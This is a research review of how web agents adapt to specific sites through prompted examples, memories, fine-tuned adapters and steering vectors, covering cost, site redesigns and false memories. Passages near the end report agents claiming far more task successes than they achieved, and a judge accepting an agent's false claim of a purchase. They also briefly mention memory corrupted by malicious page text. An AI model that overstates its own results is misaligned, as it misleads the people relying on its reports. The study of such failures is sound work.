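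In *Learn-by-interact*, Su, Sun and colleagues (2025) come closer to holding the information fixed. They generated one set of data for each benchmark and used it both as examples in the prompt and as training data for a LoRA adapter.

Their method starts from documentation and tutorials. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reads a document, writes three tasks that it suggests, and attempts them. Many attempts fail, so a language model then looks at what the agent actually did and writes new instructions to match. An agent that was supposed to count the orders for March but stopped after opening the report has produced a correct example of how to open the report. The method applies this to every unbroken stretch of a trajectory. A trajectory with $n$ actions has

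$$\frac{n(n+1)}{2}$$

such stretches, so eight actions give up to 36 examples. Two models check the results, and both must approve an example. For WebArena, 10,456 examples remained.

At every step, the agent retrieves new examples to use as context. Up to five include the current page, and up to five more fit a query the model writes. The table shows success rates in percent for the two models that Su and colleagues also trained.

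| Model and benchmark | No adaptation | Data as examples | Data as training | Share closed by examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codegemma-7B, WebArena | 3.3 | 7.6 | 14.6 | 38 |
| Codestral-22B, WebArena | 4.7 | 9.9 | 24.2 | 27 |
| Codegemma-7B, OSWorld | 0.0 | 3.5 | 6.5 | 54 |
| Codestral-22B, OSWorld | 2.2 | 5.4 | 11.7 | 34 |

In all four cases, training on the data worked better than putting the same data in the prompt. One reason may be that the prompt held at most ten examples at a time, while training used all of them. Su and colleagues found that training's advantage grew as they added data.

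The models themselves may be another reason for the gap. Codegemma and Codestral are built for programming and could hardly use a browser before training. Much of what they learned was probably how to act as a web agent, which a few examples can't teach. If a model already browses well, more of the gap would come from missing knowledge of the site, and examples might close more of it. The trained models worked without examples, so the results don't show whether adding examples would improve them further.

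Examples can be nearly useless if the agent picks the wrong ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 35.8% of WebArena tasks without examples. Drawing on the same pool of examples, it completed 36.6% when it chose them once, by their similarity to the instruction, and 48.0% when it searched again at every step, using both kinds of search. A weak result for prompting may therefore be due as much to poor search as to the limits of context, and this could also be true of the WebMix comparison.

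Two other studies support the use of examples, though neither settles whether examples can match training on websites. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Language Model Agents* (Gupta, Singh and colleagues, 2025) found that agents with well-chosen examples can rival more expensive trained agents. *Watch and Learn* (2025) extracts trajectories from online videos and uses them both as in-context examples and as training data. As examples, they raised success on OSWorld by up to three points.

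### Putting a memory in the prompt or in the choice of action

An agent can also use its memory without training and without reading it. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning*, store each past action together with a score for how well the attempt went from there. A language model assigns the scores after each attempt. When the agent reaches a similar page, the system calculates the average score $Q$ of each action there and the average $V$ of all of them. It then adjusts the model's own preference $z$ for each action:

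$$z' = z + \beta\,(Q - V)$$

The constant $\beta$ sets how much the memory counts. In one published example, the agent has to find customer reviews in the admin panel. The model scores "Catalog" at 0.90 and "Marketing" at 0.70. Earlier attempts found the reviews under "Marketing", so the adjusted scores are 0.40 for "Catalog" and 1.40 for "Marketing". If these were the only two options, the probability of clicking "Catalog" would fall from 55% to 27%.

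Li and colleagues also tried putting the same retrieved memory in the prompt. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the agent averaged 39.5% in the admin panel without memory, 48.4% with the memory in its prompt and 52.3% with adjusted preferences. On the forum, the three figures were 39.6%, 54.6% and 57.6%. Putting the memory in the prompt therefore achieved about 70% of the gain from adjusting preferences in the admin panel and 83% on the forum. Most of the improvement came from having the memory, and a smaller part from making sure the model acted on it.

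These averages cover five attempts at each task, so the agent could learn from earlier ones. But when Li and colleagues allowed only memories from other tasks, the success rate in the admin panel still rose from 37.0% to 48.4%.

Li and colleagues compare their agent's memory with training, using the same base model for both. The memory did better than fine-tuning by imitation and came close to WebRL. This is more favorable to memory than the WebMix or Learn-by-interact results, perhaps because the memory records which actions failed as well as which succeeded. Their most prominent result, 60.0% on WebArena-Lite against 46.1% for WebRL, is much less informative because it compares Gemini 2.5 Flash on its fifth attempt at each task with a trained Llama-3.1-70B.

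### Updating the weights during use

Wang, Gu and colleagues propose SOLO, a method for agents that get only one attempt at each task. SOLO saves experience in a small LoRA adapter instead of a text memory.

After each attempt, GPT-5 mini judges from the screens and actions whether the agent succeeded. If so, the attempt goes into a window that holds the four latest examples. If not, GPT-5 mini looks for a smaller task that the agent completed on the way, much as Learn-by-interact does. A second check then compares this claim with the screenshot. Each new example triggers one small training step on the whole window, as long as at least one of the four is a full success.

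SOLO doesn't train the agent to copy its own actions exactly. For every token the agent wrote, it takes the four tokens that the model considered most probable at that point and rescales their probabilities:

$$q(v) = \frac{p(v)}{\sum_{u \in \text{top 4}} p(u)}$$

Suppose the four tokens have probabilities of 0.50, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05, and all other tokens share the remaining 0.10. The training targets are then about 0.56, 0.28, 0.11 and 0.06. The update makes unlikely tokens rarer but keeps the order of the likely ones, so the agent doesn't become committed to one recorded sequence. When Wang, Gu and colleagues trained on exact copies instead, about three quarters of the WebArena attempts in the last round ran out of steps.

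SOLO was compared with two text memories on the same streams of tasks. One is the version of Agent Workflow Memory that learns during use. The other, Darwinian Memory, stores trajectories of subtasks and deletes those that keep failing. Each task came up three times. The table shows success rates in percent, averaged over three runs.

| Method | UI-TARS-7B, WebArena | Qwen3-VL-8B, WebArena | UI-TARS-7B, VisualWebArena | Qwen3-VL-8B, VisualWebArena |
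|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 20.8 | 20.1 | 16.7 | 14.8 |
| Workflow memory | 22.7 | 18.7 | 16.3 | 14.7 |
| Darwinian Memory | 22.4 | 19.2 | 17.0 | 15.7 |
| SOLO | 25.8 | 24.9 | 20.0 | 20.9 |

SOLO gained three to six points, while the text memories made little difference. The gap was less clear on a stream of phone tasks, where, with UI-TARS-7B, workflow memory reached 9.7% and SOLO reached 9.2%.

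Besides storing what it learns in weights rather than text, SOLO learns from the useful parts of failed attempts, whereas workflow memory uses only successes. When Wang, Gu and colleagues removed this second advantage, SOLO with Qwen3-VL-8B scored 21.9% on WebArena and 17.0% on VisualWebArena, and its lead over workflow memory shrank from about six points on each benchmark to between two and three. They also had to limit the stored workflows to 4,000 characters to fit them in a small model's prompt. GPT-4 gained much more from workflow memory in the original tests, so these results mainly concern small models.

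SOLO's training signal was surprisingly poor. Of the attempts that GPT-5 mini approved, only 66% on WebArena and 51% on VisualWebArena had succeeded. GPT-5 judged attempts more accurately, but using it did not improve SOLO's results. Perhaps the adapter learns general habits, such as finishing a task without detours, more than the correct route through a particular site. Without results from a specialist on the same stream, we can't tell what share of the gap SOLO closes.

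### A vector that lasts for one task

The adaptation vector of Chen and colleagues is an even smaller change to the model. The model normally multiplies its final internal state $H$ by a matrix $W$ to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. With the vector $\delta$, the scores are

$$(H + \delta)W^{\top} = HW^{\top} + \delta W^{\top}$$

Before each action, one training step adjusts $\delta$ to make the model better at predicting the text in its prompt, including the current page. In the flight-booking example, this raises the score for "Go" on the travel site.

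The method is limited because the last term in the equation is the same at every point in the text, so it gives each token a fixed bonus or penalty. That can make "Go" more likely in general, but it can't teach the agent when to click it.

Qwen2.5-14B's reported success rate on WebArena rose only from 17% to 18%. The results by site add up to 12 or 13 more tasks out of 812, about the same as the gain on the forum alone. Smaller gains in the shop and on the map roughly offset a loss of about seven tasks on GitLab. But one update per action added only 3% to the response time in a test of function calling.

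With the same model, the written rules from exploration raised success to 20%, and combining the rules with the vector raised it to 21%. Here the text helped more than changing the model, the opposite of the result with SOLO. The likely reason is that the methods had different information. The vector learns from words already in the prompt, while the rules record what happened after a click. SOLO learns from whole attempts and a verdict on each.

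### Do stronger models gain more from context?

A stronger model should be better at applying an example to a new task, and the results in *Learn-by-interact* fit this. On WebArena, examples added 4.3 points for Codegemma-7B, 5.2 for Codestral-22B, 7.7 for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 12.2 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude also solved the largest share of the tasks it had failed before, 19%, compared with 4% for Codegemma. However, Claude had the advantages of having generated the examples and of judging the answers that didn't have to match the reference word for word.

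The memory system from Li and colleagues produced a different pattern. In the admin panel, DeepSeek-V3.2 started lowest, at 32.1%, and gained 18.6 points, while Gemini 2.5 Flash gained 12.9 and GPT-5 mini gained 11.0. On the forum, GPT-5 mini started highest and gained least. In the recount of Chen and colleagues' results, the written rules also helped GPT-4o mini far more than GPT-4.1.

Both patterns make sense if context helps a model only when the model can use the information and doesn't already have it. Llama-3.1 8B seems to have been unable to use the information in the WebMix tests, since even examples from the target site hardly helped it. GPT-4.1 may already have had the information. Context should then help most when a capable model works on a site with unfamiliar rules.

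A larger gain from context doesn't mean that context comes closer to replacing training. Codestral gained more than Codegemma from the examples on WebArena, but it gained even more from training on them, so putting the examples in context closed 27% of the gap between the untrained and trained model, compared with 38% for Codegemma. Su and colleagues didn't fine-tune Claude or Gemini, so the shares for those models are unknown.

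## What does each approach cost, and how easily does it move to another site or model?

Small models usually improved more when researchers trained them on data than when they put the same data in the prompt as examples. Training costs money once, while a large hosted model costs money for every task, so whether the shop's owner should pay for training depends on how many tasks the agent will do in the admin panel.

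### A simple cost model

Suppose an agent does $n$ tasks on one site, and the site goes through $k$ redesigns in that time. The total cost is

$$C = F + kR + nc$$

Here $F$ is the cost of preparing the agent for the site, $R$ is the cost of renewing that preparation after a redesign, and $c$ is the cost of one task. A prompted model with no preparation has no $F$ or $R$, but its $c$ may be high. If approach A needs more preparation than approach B but costs less per task, A becomes cheaper, without redesigns, once

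$$n > \frac{F_A - F_B}{c_B - c_A}$$

For example, if training costs $300 more than exploring and saves 50 cents a task, it pays off after 600 tasks. If the site is redesigned twice and each redesign adds another $300 to the difference, training pays off only after 1,800 tasks.

Filling in the formula is harder, because researchers report costs in different units and usually leave some out.

| System | Before the first task | During each task |
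|---|---|---|
| Dynamics grounding | About 7 million tokens per site | Up to 53 rules in every prompt |
| WebChallenger | About 50 million tokens for all test sites | About 285,000 tokens |
| Trained world model | 14,200 examples, about 3 GPU hours | About 140 seconds |
| Plan-and-Act | 923 new trajectories, 15,000 plans, training on eight A100 GPUs | A new plan after each of about 11 actions |

### How many tasks repay an exploration?

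Chen and colleagues used about 7 million tokens to explore each WebArena site and write rules about it. WebChallenger used 47.0 million tokens on the 165 tasks of WebArena-Lite, or about 285,000 per task. At that rate, exploring one site and writing its rules takes about as many tokens as 25 tasks. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different systems, whose models have different prices per token.

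The rules lengthen every prompt, so they don't save tokens on later tasks and can help only by letting the agent complete more of them. Exploring five sites took about 35 million tokens. In the recount of the results, GPT-4.1 completed about seven more of the 812 tasks with the rules, or one extra success per 5 million exploration tokens. GPT-4o mini, the weaker model, completed about 49 more, or one per 0.7 million.

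Hwang and colleagues report WebChallenger's token counts with and without the site map. Dividing each count by the number of completed tasks gives the tokens used per completed task.

| WebChallenger with GLM-4-32B | Tokens per task | Completed tasks | Tokens per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 285,000 | 97 | 485,000 |
| Without site memory | 292,000 | 86 | 559,000 |
| Without compound actions | 393,000 | 81 | 801,000 |
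| Without reading by section | 218,000 | 68 | 529,000 |

Reading whole pages at once cuts the cost of each attempt by almost a quarter, but the agent then fails so often that each success costs more.

The map saves fewer than 7,000 tokens per task, so most of its value also comes from extra successes. How soon it makes up for the tokens used in exploration depends on how many each site took, but Hwang and colleagues report only a total of about 50 million for all 144 test sites. Most of these were live websites, which they explored less deeply than the seven simulated ones. The average is about 350,000 tokens per site, but if nearly all the tokens went to the simulated sites, each of those took about 7 million. Including exploration, the map lowers the number of tokens per completed task after about 8 tasks per site if exploration took 350,000 tokens, and after about 160 if it took 7 million.

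Both figures hold only if the map's eleven extra successes weren't luck. The figures also vary by site. On Reddit, where the map added no successes, building it might never be worthwhile.

### Time and training

Chen and colleagues present their rules as a cheap alternative to the world model that Chae and colleagues trained to predict the results of actions, which they say takes about 140 seconds per step to simulate actions. Chae and colleagues report 140.3 seconds for a whole task, with a limit of five actions, so a step takes closer to half a minute. At each step, the acting model generates 20 candidate actions, the world model predicts the results of the three most frequent, and another model scores them. An agent that tried out actions on the real site took 748.3 seconds per task and cost 6.8 times as much in model fees.

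The world model takes more preparation than the written rules, as Chen and colleagues say. They compare its 870 practice tasks with their own 50 exploration runs, which understates the gap because Chae and colleagues collected five attempts at each task. Those attempts used GPT-4o mini, though, which is cheaper than the GPT-4.1 used for the exploration runs.

Training the world model and its scorer took "around 3 GPU hours" on eight RTX 4090 consumer graphics cards. If that means three hours on each card, the total is 24 GPU hours. Either way, the training was a small job, and collecting the data probably cost more.

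Erdogan and colleagues trained Plan-and-Act's models for one pass through the data on eight A100 data-center GPUs, but don't report how long this took. They estimate that collecting 15,000 trajectories by running an agent would take days or weeks, compared with under an hour to generate their plans. That hour doesn't include producing the demonstrations and trained models they started from, which were probably the most expensive inputs.

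Plan-and-Act also takes a lot of compute to run. Its agent takes about 11 actions per task and makes a new plan after each one, so a task needs about 22 model calls, compared with about 12 if it used a single plan. The planner's calls are longer because each produces several steps with reasons, while the executor writes one action per call. Failed tasks averaged 13.4 actions and successful ones 7.5, so failures also use more compute. Erdogan and colleagues suggest letting the executor decide when to replan, which would reduce the number of calls, but they didn't test it.

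The 8-billion-parameter model needs roughly a ninth of the computation per token that the 70-billion-parameter model does, and it scored only about four points lower after the same training.

### A small trained model or a large hosted one?

A rough example in dollars is possible by combining several studies. Go-Browse cost just under $1,000 in model fees for five sites, so $200 is a fair estimate for one site's training data. For the small model's running cost, Hwang and colleagues estimate 3 cents per task at the prices of a hosting service for open models. For a large model, the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* paid $246 to run Claude Sonnet 4 on the 300 tasks of Online-Mind2Web in the cheaper of its two harnesses, or 82 cents per task. Leaving out the cost of the training run, the small model becomes cheaper after

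$$\frac{200}{0.82 - 0.03} \approx 253 \text{ tasks}$$

In the more expensive harness, Claude cost $5.26 per task, and the small model would become cheaper after 38 tasks. The choice of harness therefore changes the break-even point more than any likely error in the $200 figure. Model prices also change quickly, so a developer should repeat the calculation with current prices.

The example has a more serious flaw, because it treats a failed task as free. If a person has to step in after each failure, at a cost of $h$, an agent with success rate $s$ really costs

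$$c + (1 - s)h$$

per task. The small model trained on Go-Browse's data completed 21.7% of WebArena tasks, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 45.4%. With these rates, the small model costs $0.03 + 0.783h$ per task and the large one $0.82 + 0.546h$. The two are equal when $h$ is about $3.33. If a failure costs the company more than that, which is only a few minutes of an employee's time, the small model never becomes cheaper, however many tasks it does.

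A small model that failed less often would change this result. For a developer with a limited budget, improving the model's harness looks like the best first investment, because it raises the success rate $s$ on every site without adding to the fixed cost $F$ of the next one.

Running such a model locally is cheaper still, but slow. Hwang and colleagues ran all four of their benchmarks on a desktop computer with one RTX 3090, another consumer card. The electricity for 2,352 tasks cost about $23, or one cent per task, not counting the computer. The runs took about 20 days, an average of one task every 12 minutes. That is fast enough for overnight jobs, but not for a customer waiting for an answer. Hwang and colleagues also warn that the harness is expensive with the strongest hosted models because it makes many model calls in sequence.

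### Paying again after a redesign

A specialist needs new demonstrations and new training when its site changes enough to make the old demonstrations wrong, so $R$ can be nearly as large as $F$. In the example above, the specialist would break even only if each version of the site lasted for 253 tasks, which is about three months for a company that runs 20 tasks a week.

Updating a map can take less work than rebuilding it. When WebChallenger returns to a page it has stored, it checks which elements have changed and writes new summaries only for the sections that changed substantially. If the reports page gets a new menu, it doesn't have to explore the whole panel again.

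WebMix, which combines adapters from other sites or versions, also avoids retraining. For a new version of a familiar site, it needs one scouting visit, during which the scout attempts no tasks. With Qwen-3.5 4B, Ishmam and colleagues report 27.5% success on versions absent from training, compared with 18.3% for the unadapted model and 25.4% for an adapter trained on the version being tested. So for small models, $R$ can fall to the cost of a short visit if the developer already has adapters for several earlier versions.

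### Moving to a new model

Site-specific knowledge stored as text is the easiest to carry over to a new model, because any language model can read it. In experiments, rules written by GPT-4.1 helped GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5-14B about as much as the rules those models wrote for themselves. Guides written by the trained Seed-OSS-36B helped Qwen3-14B, and examples generated by Claude 3.5 Sonnet helped several other models.

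Most of these tests give a weaker model notes written by a stronger one. A company that upgrades does the reverse, and most of the old notes may be redundant for its new model. None of these studies used GPT-4o mini's rules with GPT-4.1, which would be the closest test of an upgrade.

There is less evidence that other memories are portable. WebATLAS ran only on Claude 4 Sonnet. WebChallenger saves its map as an ordinary data file and also ran with GPT-5 and GPT-4o mini, but Hwang and colleagues don't say whether those models used the same map. A different harness could read the file's summaries but would need new code to use the stored menus and element descriptions.

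A text memory's failure to transfer may not matter much, since exploring again is cheap. At the rate implied by WebChallenger's 3 cents per task, 7 million tokens of exploration cost about 80 cents. An expensive hosted model would cost many times more, but a cheap model can do the exploring.

An adapter can't be moved to a different model like this. The new model's weight matrices are usually different sizes, and even if the sizes match, the adapter was fitted to the old model's weights, so there is no reason to expect it to work with new ones. WebMix can also combine adapters only if they have the same base model, change the same matrices, and share the same rank and scale. A company that replaces its base model therefore has to retrain every adapter in the bank and the router that mixes them.

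The training data can be reused with a new base model. Erdogan and colleagues trained three base models on the same trajectories, plans and reasoning, and all three scored between 53% and 58% on WebArena-Lite. A company that keeps its data therefore pays only for another training run when it switches models.

A separately trained component can also keep working when the acting model changes. Chae and colleagues trained their world model on GPT-4o mini's attempts, but it raised GPT-4o's success rate by 3.8 points, almost as much as GPT-4o mini's 4.1. Its predictions are text, so the acting model doesn't need to share its weights.

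### Moving to a new site

An agent can reuse written general procedures on a new site, but not the old site's map and rules, so the company has to pay again to explore the new one.

Weights trained on one group of sites can help on another, though the benefit usually shrinks. Chae and colleagues trained a world model on recorded trajectories from Mind2Web's training sites and added it to an agent with workflow memory. Whole-task success rose from 15.3% to 25.4% on new tasks from familiar sites, from 6.2% to 8.5% on new sites, and from 9.5% to 10.1% in new domains. The gain on new sites amounts to about four of 177 tasks, though they describe the results as strong generalization. The share of correct single steps supports that description better, rising by 4.2 points on familiar sites and by 2.7 points on both new sites and new domains.

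With WebMix, a new site needs only a scouting visit at first. If the company later collects demonstrations there, it can add one adapter to the bank and retrain the router without changing the existing adapters. However, the combined adapter grows with the bank and takes more memory to store and run. For example, four adapters of rank 16 produce one of rank up to 64.

### Privacy and access to weights

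Training an adapter requires access to the model's weights or a provider that offers training as a service. Text memory needs neither because it is added to the prompt, so it is often the only practical way to adapt the strongest commercial models.

Using a hosted model means sending it the pages the agent reads, which in an admin panel can include customers' names, addresses and orders. Ishmam and colleagues give privacy as one reason for using small open models, and Hwang and colleagues point out that a local model can keep sensitive browsing on the user's device.

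Running the final agent locally doesn't protect data already sent to an external model. Plan-and-Act's open models learned from plans that GPT-4o wrote after reading trajectories from the sites, and the rules for Qwen2.5-14B passed through o3 even when Qwen had done the exploring. A company with strict policies on customer data would also need local models for exploration and data generation, or a copy of the site filled with invented customers. The copy is probably better, since an exploring agent can also press "Delete" there safely.

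The stored material also needs protection. If an explorer saw a customer's name, an employee can delete it from a text memory. To be sure the name is gone from an adapter, the company has to remove it from the training data and retrain the adapter.

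## What goes wrong when a site changes or a memory is false?

An agent's knowledge of a site can go out of date or be wrong from the start. For example, a redesign of a shop's admin panel can move the order report to another menu, or the agent can store a bad route to the report because it mistook a failed attempt for a success. Either way, the agent may wrongly tell the shop's owner that the task is done.

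### The same sites in six designs

Ishmam and Marino's *TimeWarp* has a wiki, a news site and a shop in designs from six eras, with the same content and the same 231 goals in every design. Some of the oldest pages have the search box at the bottom. The fifth design replaces some labels with icons and adds pop-up advertisements to the shop.

They fine-tuned small models on some of the designs and tested them on all six. The table shows success rates in percent.

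| Model and training data | Design 1 | Design 2 | Design 3 | Design 4 | Design 5 | Design 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 4B, untrained | 22.0 | 18.4 | 19.4 | 20.7 | 18.8 | 23.0 |
| Qwen-3 4B, design 1 | 23.0 | 19.1 | 16.5 | 15.2 | 9.7 | 12.9 |
| Qwen-3 4B, design 5 | 13.6 | 18.8 | 15.5 | 16.8 | 20.1 | 17.8 |
| Qwen-3 4B, designs 1 to 5 | 31.7 | 30.4 | 31.7 | 31.3 | 31.0 | 29.7 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, design 1 | 18.1 | 15.9 | 12.0 | 17.8 | 7.1 | 11.7 |
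| Llama-3.1 8B, designs 1 to 5 | 29.1 | 27.9 | 25.6 | 25.2 | 24.3 | 26.2 |

Training Qwen on design 1 raised its success rate by one point on that design but lowered it by nine points on design 5, to about half that of the untrained model. The trained Llama's success rate also fell by more than half between designs 1 and 5, but it still did better than the untrained Llama, which completed under 1% of tasks.

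Training on five designs seems to fix most of this. Qwen completed 29.7% of tasks on design 6, which it had never seen, nearly as many as on the designs it knew. The gain may come partly from more data, since five designs supply about five times as many trajectories as one, and Ishmam and Marino don't report a test with the same number from a single design. Even training on all six designs left Qwen with an average of 18.5%, below the untrained model's 20.4%, when it learned to imitate only the teacher's actions. It reached 37.7% when it also learned the teacher's written reasoning, plans and notes. Even this full method didn't help the version of Qwen that reasons at length by default handle a new design. That version scored 27.9% on design 6 after training on the other five, and 29.5% with no training.

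Retraining a model after a redesign can also make it worse at the old design. Models trained on design 6 and then design 1 got worse at design 6. This is a problem for the many sites that show different designs to different users at the same time, though a company could accept it if the old design were gone for good.

Some agents are sensitive to a page's design even without fine-tuning. When Qwen-3 VL 8B worked from screenshots with numbered elements, it scored between 2.6% and 21.4%, depending on the design. Its scores varied less with accessibility trees, from 19.4% to 27.5%, probably because a redesign changes a page's appearance more than its underlying text.

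### Fixed tasks on disturbed pages

*StressWeb* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) built ten websites with 149 tasks and then disturbed the pages in six ways. It tested eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and measured how many task checkpoints each one passed. The table shows the average across the models.

| Disturbance | Checkpoints passed (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 53.9 |
| Decoy elements and broken-up text in the page's code | 49.8 |
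| Actions that fail at random | 46.1 |
| Moved, rotated or resized elements | 45.8 |
| Pop-ups | 43.0 |
| Double-click required, with a notice on the page | 31.3 |
| Double-click required, without a notice | 26.2 |

People passed every checkpoint in all seven conditions, in about eight steps per task. The agents coped fairly well with changes in appearance, but not with clicks that no longer did what they expected. The travel site whose "Go" button opened a pop-up is an example of this semantic mismatch. In the hardest condition, the models averaged 82 to 98 of the 100 steps allowed, so many attempts probably ran out of steps.

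Few real redesigns replace single clicks with double clicks, so these drops don't show how much a typical redesign would hurt performance. The agents also had no stored knowledge of the sites. Even a rule that seems ideal to store, such as "double-click to open", may help little, because the notice on the page gave agents the same information and added only five points.

The agents also judged their own work poorly. Bai and colleagues found that the gap between claimed and actual successes grew when clicks began to have different effects. In the worst case, an agent claimed 5.3 times as many successes as it had achieved.

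### Do memories survive a redesign better than weights?

No published experiment appears to test a stored memory and a fine-tuned model on the same redesign. El Hattami, Chapados and Pal (2026) ran the closest test of memory in *SKILL.nb*, moving 180 WebArena tasks from GitLab 15 to GitLab 16 and 18. They compared their own system with Agent Workflow Memory and *ReasoningBank* (2025), which stores short written strategies. The table shows how many tasks each system completed on GitLab 18.

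| System | Memory built on GitLab 18 | Memory from GitLab 15, not updated |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Workflow Memory | 88 | 62 |
| ReasoningBank | 90 | 70 |
| SKILL.nb | 110 | 111 |

El Hattami and colleagues conclude that the old memories of the first two systems did harm. That may be right, but the agents with new memories could also keep learning during the test, while those with old memories could not. Testing an agent with no memory on GitLab 18 would settle the question, but they don't report such a test. An agent with no memory completed 31.2% of the tasks on GitLab 15, and Agent Workflow Memory completed 34.4% on GitLab 18 with its old workflows. Since every system tested on both versions scored higher on the newer one, the agent with no memory might have matched Agent Workflow Memory on GitLab 18.

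SKILL.nb avoids the loss by storing each step in up to three forms: a program, a written procedure and a short statement of purpose. It checks the page before and after the step. If the program no longer passes the checks, the agent tries the procedure, and if that fails, it works from the purpose alone. When a button is renamed, the agent can then make some extra model calls instead of failing the whole task. On 258 hard WebArena tasks, the full system completed 38.4%, compared with 33.3% using only text and 31.0% using only programs.

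Qwen lost more than half its success between designs 1 and 5, and Agent Workflow Memory lost about 30% of its successes when its workflows weren't refreshed. The models, sites and sizes of the redesigns all differed, so these results don't show whether memory or fine-tuning handles change better. Text memory is easier to repair, since an employee can correct one line, while a model fine-tuned for the site needs retraining unless WebMix can combine adapters from earlier versions.

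### What lasts and what expires

Some knowledge of the admin panel, such as the fact that it can count orders by month, will stay true after almost any redesign. The instruction to click "Reports" and then "Orders" works until someone rearranges the menu, and an element number may change the next time the page loads.

Ishmam and Marino relied on this difference to collect their training data. For each goal, a person refined a plan after using only one design of the site, and a teacher agent then followed the plan in all six designs. It succeeded on 757 of 768 training tasks. They couldn't have replayed one recorded trajectory on every design. Similarly, *Procedural Memory Under Change* (Cao, 2026) describes code for TimeWarp's shop that read prices and pressed buttons. The code needed repairs for three of the designs, while the written shopping procedure apparently stayed the same.

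Developers of phone agents make the same distinction. *MobiAgent* (2025) notes that screen coordinates go out of date more often than high-level experience. Before repeating a stored tap, its agent checks whether the same button is still there. *MAGNET* (2026) links the different appearances of a button to its function, so the agent can still recognize the button after its icon changes.

Changes that produce no error are the most dangerous. *Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) studied them in calendar, task and mail services that agents call directly, without a web page. In one test, the calendar's "attendees" field was renamed "guests". The calendar still accepted requests with the old name but saved the event with no participants. Other tests reversed the meaning of a number, such as whether priority 1 is the highest or the lowest.

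When the documentation didn't explain what the numbers meant, agents with no experience of the service succeeded 63% of the time, compared with 100% for agents with current experience and 23% for agents with outdated experience. In a related test, agents with outdated experience entered the right content, such as the right participants, in at least 95% of runs, but they used the interface incorrectly.

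The shop's panel could change in the same way. If its date fields switched from month-first to day-first, an agent with the old rule would type 03/04/2022 for March 4 and get the orders for April 3. This mistake would be harder to notice than one caused by a renamed button, which would make the agent's click fail.

Telling agents that the service had changed raised success only from 46% to 50% when the documentation was complete. Telling them to read back what they had saved and correct it raised success to 91% with complete documentation and 69% with incomplete documentation, but more than doubled the number of model calls. The agents needed this instruction because experience had made them stop checking. At most 6% of experienced agents looked at the documentation before acting.

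An outdated procedure may do no harm if the agent can see the current facts. Cao gave a small model wrong or incomplete shopping procedures along with all the prices and discounts it needed, and the model never made the errors that following them would have caused. The study was very small, with 32 single answers, and the model didn't have to look for anything on a website.

### How a failed attempt becomes a memory

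Suppose the shop's owner asks for the number of orders in March. The agent opens the report and enters the dates but forgets to click "Show Report", so it answers "14", a number left over from an earlier search. Because the page and dates are right and the answer is plausible, a language model judging the attempt approves it. The agent then extracts a workflow that omits the click and repeats the error whenever someone asks for an order count. The later answers look plausible too, so the judge may approve them and the agent may build further workflows on the faulty one.

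*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) measured how often judges make this mistake by comparing the verdicts of 12 judges with expert labels for 1,302 attempts by web agents. Even with the best judge, about 30% of the approved attempts had failed. Judges often accepted the agent's own account. For example, an agent told to buy a box of cereal put it in the cart and stopped, but the judge wrote that the agent had purchased it.

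The share of false memories also depends on how good the agent is. If an agent succeeds at a rate $s$, and the judge approves a share $t$ of its successes and a share $f$ of its failures, the share of approved attempts that really succeeded is

$$\frac{st}{st + (1-s)f}$$

Suppose a judge approves 80% of an agent's successful attempts and 20% of its failed ones. If the agent completes 60% of its tasks, 86% of the approved attempts are real successes, but if it completes 20%, only half are. Weak agents, which have the most to learn from a memory, therefore also store the most errors in it.

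Newer judges are stricter. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, built one that writes its criteria before seeing the attempt and then looks for the screenshots relevant to each criterion. It approved 1% to 8% of failed attempts, compared with at least 45% for WebVoyager's judge and at least 22% for WebJudge. They credit the design for this improvement, though their judge also uses a newer model than the other two. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) retested judges on 292 of the attempts that Lù and colleagues had collected. Of the attempts that conventional language-model judges approved, 77% to 89% had succeeded, but these judges approved only 35% to 65% of all successful attempts. Missing some successes is reasonable when building a memory, since each miss loses one workflow, while a failure stored as a success can spoil many tasks.

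Some memories are useful even when the judge that decides whether an attempt succeeded is inaccurate. ReasoningBank simulated judges with accuracies between 70% and 90%, and success on WebArena's shopping tasks hardly changed. Unlike a list of clicks, a general strategy such as rechecking a product's identifier is good advice even if it comes from a failed attempt.

Updating a memory can also break parts of it that worked. When El Hattami and colleagues let each system revise its memory after a failure, the revisions introduced new failures in 15% of cases for ReasoningBank, 17% for Agent Workflow Memory, and 4.2% for SKILL.nb, which tests a repair before saving it.

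Web pages can corrupt a memory too, if an agent stores false or malicious text from them as fact.

### Correct memories that mislead

A memory can be accurate and still lower success because it doesn't fit the task. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ADAMEM* using WebShop, a simulated store that scores purchases from 0 to 100 by how well they match the request. The agent averaged 71.4 without memory, 65.4 with a complete old trajectory in its prompt, and 68.6 with a ReasoningBank strategy. The system chose both kinds of memory at the start of the task, when the agent had seen only the store's homepage. ADAMEM can search its memory again during the task and write a short strategy for the current page, which raised the average to 74.2.

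Longer prompts can also lower success rates. On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based simulation, raising the number of old trajectories in the prompt from 1 to 16 cut success from 52.1% to 47.8%. When ADAMEM condensed the same number of retrieved experiences into a short strategy, success rose from 54.0% to 64.0%. The extra experience was useful, but apparently not as raw text. The long lists of rules that lowered GPT-4.1's scores on three WebArena sites may have had a similar effect.

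A small model may also be unable to use good advice. In *WebCoach* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025), a second model reads summaries of past attempts and advises the agent during WebVoyager tasks. The best set-up raised a 38-billion-parameter model's success rate from 47.3% to 61.4%. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 32.8% without advice and between 28.8% and 31.1% in three set-ups with it. Each of these differences could be due to chance, though all three were drops. The agent software's own judge decided which attempts had succeeded, so the scores may include false successes.

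### Exploring a live account

Exploration is safe on a copy of a shop that researchers can reset. In the owner's real admin panel, the agent could refund a customer, email every subscriber or delete a product. The owner may be able to restore the product, but can't unsend the emails. The agent can't easily avoid such actions by being careful, because it is exploring to find out what the buttons do.

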